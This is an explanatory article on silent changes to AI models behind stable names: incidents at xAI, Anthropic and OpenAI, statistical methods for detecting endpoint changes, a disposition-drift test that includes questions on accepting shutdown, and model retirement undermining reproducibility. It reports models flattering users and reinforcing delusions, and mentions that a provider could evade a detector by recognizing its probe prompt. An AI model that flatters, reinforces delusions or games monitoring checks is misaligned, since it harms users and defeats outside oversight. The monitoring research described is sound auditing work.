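A change to the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behavior within hours without changing the weights. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that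 whoever made the change got around the company's review process. xAI had blamed an earlier unauthorized change for a February incident in which Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI's explanation places the change in the bot on X, so normal answers through the API would not have refuted the reports. Even with an explanation from the company, some of the behavior remained hard to attribute. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

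xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated history of changes to files. Testers can compare the date of an odd result with that history, as long as they trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

Anthropic had a more complicated case in spring 2026. Users of Claude Code complained for weeks that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. It had also tried to save computation by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Finally, it had added word limits to the system prompt. For someone using Claude Opus 4.6 with the default settings, the dates work out as follows:

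| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Other change in force |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Medium | None |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Bug that deletes earlier reasoning |
| April 7 to 9 | High | Bug that deletes earlier reasoning |
| April 10 to 15 | High | None |
| April 16 to 19 | High | Word limits in the system prompt |

The model's name stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic says that the API was not affected.

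At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems. Its internal evaluations did not show them, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find, one of them by hiding it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed that the word limits had cost 3%. A developer's failure to reproduce a finding is therefore weak evidence that the tester was wrong, unless the developer used the same build, settings and kind of session. (These were measures of quality. Anthropic did not report whether refusals changed.)

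### Faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, some Claude models gave worse answers, although Anthropic had not meant to change them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Another corrupted the output, in some cases by inserting characters outside the basic English set. The third, an error in code compiled for Google's chips, affected a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, about 32 answers in a test of 200 prompts would have come from the wrong servers, and the tester could not have identified them from the model's name.

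The faults affected different models at different times. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that one bug affected Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Separate faults had affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models.

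The bugs also lasted longer on some platforms than on others. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, a challenge that other engineers pointed to, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the main routing fix to September 4 and its completion to September 16 on Google's Vertex AI and September 18 on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic had marked the incident as resolved on its status page on September 17. A tester comparing Anthropic's API with Bedrock in the second week of September could have found a difference that came from neither the model's weights nor either company's safeguards.

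Users at first took the bad answers for ordinary variation. It is just as easy to mistake ordinary variation for a change in the model. Chishti and colleagues found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggested that a silent infrastructure change was the cause. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

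### GPT-5's reversal between August and October 2025

The largest reported change under one name was in gpt-5-chat-latest, the API alias that Kirgis and colleagues used in their study of delusional conversations. They compared their API results from early October with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had based their method on. Both sets used the same 14 opening messages, and GPT-5 graded both for this comparison.

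In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found that this ratio had roughly reversed. Their human graders found a smaller difference in the October conversations, with about 2.6 times as much positive behavior as negative.

The version probably changed in this case, although the name and interface stayed the same. The alias was meant to follow ChatGPT's GPT-5 snapshot, and OpenAI announced a new version of that model on October 3. Kirgis and colleagues, however, present the case as a change within the same model, product, interface and version.

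On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, after training it to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to help. The same update changed the router, which had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. The router now sent those parts to the updated GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning.

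On October 27, OpenAI published scores for the versions of August 15 and October 3. They show the share of responses that did not break its content rules:

| OpenAI's test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

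The largest improvement is on the subject that Spiral-Bench covers, and it is big enough to make a reversal believable. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low, and some of the rise would have occurred with almost any other model. The update also slightly raised the rate of false answers on a set of short factual questions, from 49% to 52%.

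An update to the snapshot behind the alias is therefore the most likely explanation, but the dates make this uncertain. OpenAI announced that the update was starting to reach ChatGPT users but did not mention the API. Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to early October, and any conversation before October 3 could have used the new version only if the API got it before ChatGPT did. It is also unclear which version they tested in August. GPT-5 launched on August 7, so a mid-August test could have used either the launch version or the one that OpenAI dates to August 15.

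Differences between the two tests could also have contributed. The October requests went through OpenRouter, and different people ran the conversations, although Spiral-Bench's creator, Sam Paech, is an author of both. A general change in the grader, the simulated user or the route is unlikely to explain GPT-5's improvement, because GPT-4o's API results were about the same in August and October. GPT-4o had behaved badly enough in August that a more lenient setup could have raised its scores substantially. A filter, hidden instruction or setting that affected only GPT-5 could still explain the improvement. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, even with only 14 conversations on each date.

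Nobody outside OpenAI can now settle the question by repeating the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* marks the alias as deprecated, lists no dated snapshots for it, and says only that it points to a version "previously used in ChatGPT". OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing when the alias moved and running the 14 openings on its August 15 and October 3 versions.

OpenAI published a dated notice on the day the ChatGPT update began, so "silent" is too strong a word for that change. For the API, the notice did not say when the alias would change, which is what a researcher needed to know. The reversal is good evidence that a result for an alias can go out of date within weeks, but not that OpenAI hid an update.

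### Why developers make changes without notice

Speed is the best argument for changing a model without testing and documenting the change first. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's flattery on a Sunday night because a system prompt is quick to edit, and waiting to do both would have left users with the worse version for longer. But a company can act quickly and still publish a short notice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the o4-mini snapshot.

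Developers can also misjudge which changes matter. OpenAI did not actively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The April 25 entry in its release notes mentioned subtle changes to the way GPT-4o responds but did not mention flattery. Sometimes a company doesn't know how to describe what it has changed. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to explain exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

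Some changes are experiments. OpenAI tries new models on a small share of users before a launch, and adjusts how long its models reason based on what it learns from users. If a tester's account is included in an experiment, the tester could be reporting on a version that most people never received.

Secrecy can also protect a safeguard. A detailed description of a new classifier would help attackers work out how to avoid it, and news that an update had fixed a jailbreak would encourage them to look for places still running the old version. This is a reason to withhold how a filter works, but a much weaker reason to withhold the date it changed. The date would be of little help to attackers and would let testers separate results from before and after the change.

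Without that date, a tester who gets fewer harmful answers on a second run cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problem, a filter now hides it, or the first result was due to chance. The developer can answer almost any criticism by saying the model has since improved, and outsiders can't check that claim if the old version is gone. Testers who want to be fair to the company may also keep publishing a finding that it has already dealt with.

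After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. It has done better since then, publishing dated entries for several changes in tone and style in 2026. The promise could not cover accidental changes, such as the cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time, which OpenAI disclosed 25 days after making it.

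## Detecting a change from outside

When a provider does not date its changes, a tester can look for them by sending an endpoint the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Unlike tests against published weights, this method also works on closed models, because it needs only the endpoint's own earlier answers for comparison. It can show that the system behind a name has changed, but not which version was running at the time of either test.

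### Telling a change from ordinary variation

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, partly by design. The API picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Servers process different customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with server load, slightly alters the results of the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who concluded that changing load is the main reason nearly all endpoints are inconsistent.

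Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each of 200 harmful prompts. If a tester runs the set twice on the same day, chance alone can easily produce refusal rates up to 6 percentage points apart. A fall from 91% in May to 87% in June would therefore not show that the model had been updated.

Statisticians call detecting a change from outside a two-sample problem. The tester has one set of answers from each date and calculates the p-value, which is how often an unchanged system would produce two sets at least this different. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 5%, the tester declares a change.

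The threshold is also the false-alarm rate, so a test with a 5% threshold will flag an unchanged system 5% of the time. A test can also miss a real change, and its power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. With a fixed number of requests, a tester can reduce false alarms only by missing more changes. More requests can reduce both errors but cost more. DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

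### Log probability tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost of detecting a change to almost nothing by requesting a single token and reading the log probabilities returned with it.

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these, so a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers show how likely the alternatives to the chosen token were, which the output text alone doesn't show.

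Log probabilities don't depend on the random choice of token, but they still fluctuate with the batch and the machine that handles the request. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks, each token's value moved around a steady average. Their test therefore compares averages:

1. Send "x" ten times, asking for one token of output and its log probabilities. Do the same on a later date.
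2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier replies, and separately over the later ones.
4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two dates many times, as in Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

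For example, suppose two tokens average −0.70 and −1.20 in May, and −0.75 and −1.10 in June. The absolute differences are 0.05 and 0.10, so S is 0.075. The shuffles show whether an S that large is unusual for this endpoint.

One meaningless prompt is enough to detect a change because further training or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. The researchers compared 16 prompts and found that the longest worked only slightly better than the prompt "x".

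To measure sensitivity, they made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies further, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher value when comparing the original with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

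| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test on text | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log probability tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is clearer in cost than in overall accuracy. But it was much better at detecting the smallest changes, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights based on one example conversation.

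LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Hosts of open-weight models accounted for most of the endpoints and 34 of the changes. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

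Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes. When the researchers asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, so the alarms about its endpoints are more believable, but this doesn't confirm any of them.

The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. A provider can also block requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the prompt "x" and return stored values.

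### When the API returns only text

In February 2026, the same four researchers and two new co-authors removed the need for log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two possible first words for its response.

A model gives each possible token a score, and the temperature determines how strongly the API favors the token with the highest score. If only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, and one scores d higher than the other, the higher-scoring token's probability at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). Suppose the two scores are tied, so that each token appears half the time, and an update then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 50.2%, which would take a huge number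 of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the endpoint almost always returns the same token.

The same update would not show up on an ordinary prompt. If the leading token is ahead by 5, a change of 0.01 leaves it ahead, and at low temperature the API returns the same word before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect on a prompt with one clear leading token but, in almost every case, increasingly easy to detect on a prompt where the top tokens are tied.

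Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and server fluctuations push near-ties one way and then the other. To find prompts that produce near-ties, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer, then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five prompts with three answers each, so each check takes only 15 short requests.

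Three answers to one prompt would not be enough. If k words are tied, the chance that n answers miss at least one of them is at most k(1 − 1/k)^n. For two words, that is 25% with three answers and 0.2% with ten. An unchanged model will often give the same word three times in a row, but it will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, so the method averages the differences across prompts.

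The method scored 0.90 on altered copies of nine open-weight models, on the scale in the table above, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. It scored 0.87 on copies with a single step of fine-tuning. The best competing text-only method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Border inputs are common on commercial APIs. The team searched 131 endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. An earlier search had also found them on closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the team could not see the first word it generated. The same problem would affect any model that must reason before answering and hides that reasoning.

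In the live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is publicly confirmed by Together AI's changelog, which records that the company redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different one on January 29, 2026. The researchers counted a change only if the new behavior lasted at least four days, so they would have ignored an update that the provider reversed sooner.

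*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another text-only system, which makes many more requests but does not have to find special prompts for each model. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the meanings of the replies with those of an earlier set. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit compression at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. When the system flagged the Kimi K2 model at a host called Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

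### Measuring whether behavior changed

The Parasail alarm was correct, but it was not evidence that the model had become less safe. One of the 37 changes from the log probability trial was probably just as harmless. The tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. A tester has to ask the model questions about safety to find out whether its safety has changed.

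*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test for changes in a model's disposition between versions. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Thirty questions test whether the model declines to expand its own resources or influence, and 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A separate AI model labels every answer as aligned or not, and drift is the difference between the two versions' percentages of aligned answers.

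Kaplan first ran each of 40 model configurations twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, matching the 5% expected by chance.

He then calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. (The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance.) A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the measured difference to pass that mark in 80% of tests. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the detectable drift.

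For self-interest, the smallest detectable drift ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, because that part of the test has only 35 questions. A tester using that part would probably miss a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, which could matter a great deal to the public.

When Kaplan finds no drift, he reports how much drift his test could have missed. He takes the 90% confidence interval for the difference and gives the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. One of his tests used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that he had fine-tuned on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, this method put its self-interest result within 3 points of the result for a version trained only on correct advice. This is much more useful than reporting "no significant change", which could also describe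 a test too small to detect anything.

The limit applies only to the tested configuration. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the comparison model. Providers sometimes change how long a model reasons without renaming it, so a tester should run the questions with reasoning on and off if the API allows it.

A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, a model trained entirely on harmful advice fell by about 18 points on self-interest, but its average across seven kinds of behavior did not change significantly.

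Kaplan tested only two small open-weight models that he had altered himself, not closed models or provider updates. Outside testers would face more noise than he did, because his readings of one unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, and a customer of a commercial API cannot choose the server.

The AI model that grades the answers can also change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader and found that average scores for identical answers rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li's solution is to have the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that humans have already labeled, so that a shift in those scores reveals a change in the grader. Testers who keep all the old answers can also regrade the old and new answers with the same model on the same day.

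| Method | What the API must provide | Requests per check | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | Something in the system changed |
| Border inputs | Visible first word, low temperature | 15, after an initial search | Something in the system changed |
| Kaplan's instrument | Text | 790 | A particular behavior changed |

A tester can combine the methods by running a cheap check every day and asking the more expensive behavioral safety questions when the check indicates a change. The safety questions are still needed when the cheap check finds nothing, because some safeguards can change without affecting it.

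### Eighteen false alarms a year

Suppose a tester checks an endpoint every day and declares a change whenever the p-value is below 5%. If the model never changes, the tester should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. A tester who reports the first alarm as a silent update will probably accuse the provider wrongly within a month.

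A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more changes. The table assumes a change of 2.8 standard errors, which a single check at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time.

| When the tester declares a change | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the change in one day's testing |
|---|---|---|
| p-value below 5% | 18 | 80% |
| p-value below 1% | 3.7 | 59% |
| p-value below 0.1% | 0.4 | 31% |
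| Below 5%, and again in a second check of the same size | 0.9 | 64% |
| Below 5%, and again in a second check four times as large | 0.9 | 80% |

A confirmation test gives better results than a stricter threshold. On an unchanged model, both the first check and the confirmation will give a false alarm 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. A single check with a threshold of 0.25% would have the same false-alarm rate but would catch the change only 41% of the time. The tester needs to confirm a result on an unchanged model about 18 times a year, so even if the second check uses four times as many requests, the year's total rises by only about 20%.

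The second check must use new answers, because re-analyzing the same ones would repeat any chance result. The tester should also collect a large reference sample at the start. If that sample happens to be unusual, it will skew every later comparison, and false alarms will come in clusters.

If a change lasts, lower power mainly delays its discovery. At a threshold of 0.1%, a daily check would take about three days on average to catch the change in the table. That delay is acceptable for an update that stays in place for months. But OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini in less than a week, and a strict test could have missed it.

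Monitoring many endpoints produces many false alarms. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints at the 5% significance level would produce about 227 a day. In their live trial of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when the statistic exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This makes ordinary noise a less likely explanation for the 37 changes they found, but they could not tell how many smaller changes the rule missed.

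Checking after every new answer makes false alarms even more likely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that standard tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, while continuous monitoring adds another chance of a false alarm at every check. Li repeated a test at the 5% significance level after each new score from an unchanged grader. The test gave at least one false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

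Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new result at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The tester can therefore check the stake at any time and declare a change if it reaches 20. Li's sequential test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm and raised false alarms in 3% of runs. Leshin and colleagues also accumulate evidence this way, so a subtle change such as the small shift in temperature can take many checks to trigger an alarm.

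### Changes that these tests miss

A provider can tighten or remove a classifier that responds only to hazardous requests without changing the results of any of these checks. The prompt "x" does not look like a question about pathogens, so it gets through both before and after the change. Kaplan's questions would also miss a change in a biology classifier, because he left chemical and biological weapons out of his harmful requests.

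A tester could add such requests to the daily set, but might then mistake a restriction on a flagged account for a model update. Running the same prompts from a second account with a different history would help tell the two apart, if the provider's terms allow it.

API monitoring also cannot detect a change confined to the consumer app, such as a new system prompt or routing rule. Consumer apps generally do not show log probabilities or let users set the temperature, so the two cheapest methods will not work there. Kaplan's questions would work, but each check requires submitting hundreds of them through a website.

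Some faults appear only in long conversations. A test that opens a new session for every prompt would not have triggered the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Testers may also miss an update that goes to only some accounts, because their own account may never receive it.

All of these methods also need answers from before the change. A tester who starts monitoring after a developer disputes a finding can detect the next update, but not one that happened between the original test and the developer's reply. For that period, the only evidence is whatever the tester saved at the time, unless the old snapshot can still be run.

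## When the tested snapshot has been retired

Rerunning a snapshot is usually the best way to settle a dispute about its behavior, but it may have been retired by the time anyone disputes the result. Studies often take more than a year to reach print. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists five Claude 4 snapshots that the company retired or scheduled for retirement in 2026. Judging by the dates in their identifiers, each was available for only 12 to 15 months.

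### Results that appear after the model has gone

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group.

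The experiment ended on October 14, 2024, and Nature Medicine published the results on February 9, 2026, almost 16 months later. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for that week. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports OpenAI's reply that the models now in ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the tested model, which the company had phased out. Meta, which makes Llama, did not respond.

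"Phased out" was true of ChatGPT but not of the API, which the researchers had used. OpenAI did not announce the end of its remaining GPT-4o snapshots there until October 2026, and will serve them until January 14, 2027. When it replied, anyone could still have compared GPT-4o with a newer model on the same task. (It might not have been the same snapshot, because the paper's main text gives no dated identifier.)

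OpenAI's evidence addresses only part of the finding. The company cited internal data showing fewer false statements and fewer errors in urgent situations, but the old models already did well when they had all the facts. The problems arose when users talked to the models. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues examined, the user's first message left out information the model needed. OpenAI also said that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which could help with this problem. Testing this would take another trial with real people, because the simulated patients in the study did not reliably predict how the human participants did.

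A second health study had a similar delay. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers put health questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI in February 2025, and that experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. BMJ Open published the results 14 months after the test, when OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI and Google declined to comment for The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, and DeepSeek and xAI did not respond, so readers learned nothing from these companies about what had changed since the test.

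In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is by extracting model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers. They analyzed 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models. The provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared in only 2.9% of cases. But in 41.6% of cases, including those, the retirement date was no later than two years after publication. A third of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement.

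The 41.6% figure is already too low because Wolfrath and colleagues collected their retirement dates in July, when GPT-4o had none. GPT-4o accounts for 1,318 mentions, so OpenAI's October retirement announcement could raise the share to as much as 56%.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that when the researchers returned to eight model variants they had tested, four were no longer available. All four had been withdrawn a month after the measurements. The researchers had wanted to explain an earlier failure, which could have come from the models, the provider, a timeout or their own software, but they could not reproduce it without the withdrawn models.

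### How much notice providers give

A notice period is the time between announcing a retirement and carrying it out. The table below compares the minimum notice periods in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies, with separate rows for Google's two services. The Mistral figures come from its *Model lifecycle policy*, and the Microsoft figures come from a 2025 version of its policy. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which covers the public documents of six companies as examined in October, is the source for Google and Together AI.

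| Service | Generally available models | Previews and other cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Mistral | 6 months | 1 month |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No separate period |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | 30 days for previews |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 days before redirecting a name |
| Google's Gemini API | None stated | 2 weeks for previews |
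| Google Cloud | Retirement date usually set at release | Not covered here |

For someone planning a study, a retirement date announced early is more useful than a long notice period. Google usually publishes one when it releases a stable model version on its cloud. Anthropic and Microsoft give a date before which they will not retire a model, typically a year after launch.

Companies do not always keep to their own minimum notice periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, though Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1. Mistral gave three months instead of six for Mistral Large 2411. A September 29 entry in Mistral's changelog lists two other models for retirement the next day, although customers may have been told earlier in some other way. Every retirement on Anthropic's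 list met the 60-day minimum, several with no more than two days to spare.

Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. Companies publish notice periods in documentation, which they can edit. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's page, for example, new customers could not use deprecated models, so a tester who opened an account to check someone else's result would have been unable to do so. The current version no longer includes that rule.

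A model can also be retired on one host before another. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on Azure on October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate. A tester who finds a snapshot gone from one host should check others, while allowing for their different filters and settings.

Under these schedules, it will soon be too late to settle several disputes by retesting the original snapshots. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. By mid-January 2027, at least five of the six models that OpenAI and Anthropic tested for each other in 2025 will be gone from their developers' APIs.

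### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini also measured how well an old result describes what a provider serves a year later. In a simulated venture fund, each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, decided whether to invest, and named an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

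The first round, on September 14, 2025, covered four models. Facchini tested six models exactly a year later and six again in mid-October 2026, this time with six different pitches. The study took 248,400 API calls over 13 months.

The main result was that founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than otherwise identical founders from less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini uses this result only to see how long a measurement stays valid, and does not argue that the difference is unfair.

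A year later, Facchini could repeat the test on only one of the four original models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used, though anyone with the hardware can still run its published weights.

The fourth model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, behaved differently under the same identifier, even though the prompts were identical. Its elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the gap in money shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000. A premium for founders with French names, 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared. A joint test of all nine measured effects found a change that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005).

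The evidence about any single effect is weaker. None of the nine changes was significant on its own once Facchini corrected for multiple tests and allowed for the small number of names. The 2025 responses were stored without the name of the model that produced them, so only the code shows which model Facchini tested. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the changes. GPT-4.1's premium barely moved when Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, but Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same period, a bigger change than GPT-4.1's in a year.

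The successors to the four models also favored elite graduates, but by different amounts:

| Original and successor | Premium in standard deviations | Premium in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37, 0.34 | 12,966, 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42, 0.41 | 32,141, 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24, 0.77 | 31,421, 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23, 0.51 | 24,084, 19,691 |

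The GPT-4.1 figures come from September 2026, when Facchini tested the model and its successor on the same day. The tests in the other pairs were a year apart. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium was significant after correction across all the pairs.

Whether a successor looks better can depend on the measure. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but fell in euros, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. With DeepSeek, the gap in how often founders got funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the average amount among funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

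### Evidence that expires before the problem does

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the tested property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. An organization that runs its own copy of open weights decides when they change, so its audit stays valid until then. An API customer can't control when the model changes. If a bias is common to a class of models but the audit covers only one model on an API, the audit evidence can become outdated even though the bias persists.

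In this study, the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October 2026, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A fund with a 2025 audit could reasonably expect its current model to favor elite graduates, but not know by how much. This matters for regulation because New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, longer than any notice period in the table above.

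The theory has had only a limited test. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data, and chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present in every model. Those traits made it likely to persist. Developers may also have had little reason to remove the premium, whereas they train each new model to refuse dangerous requests.

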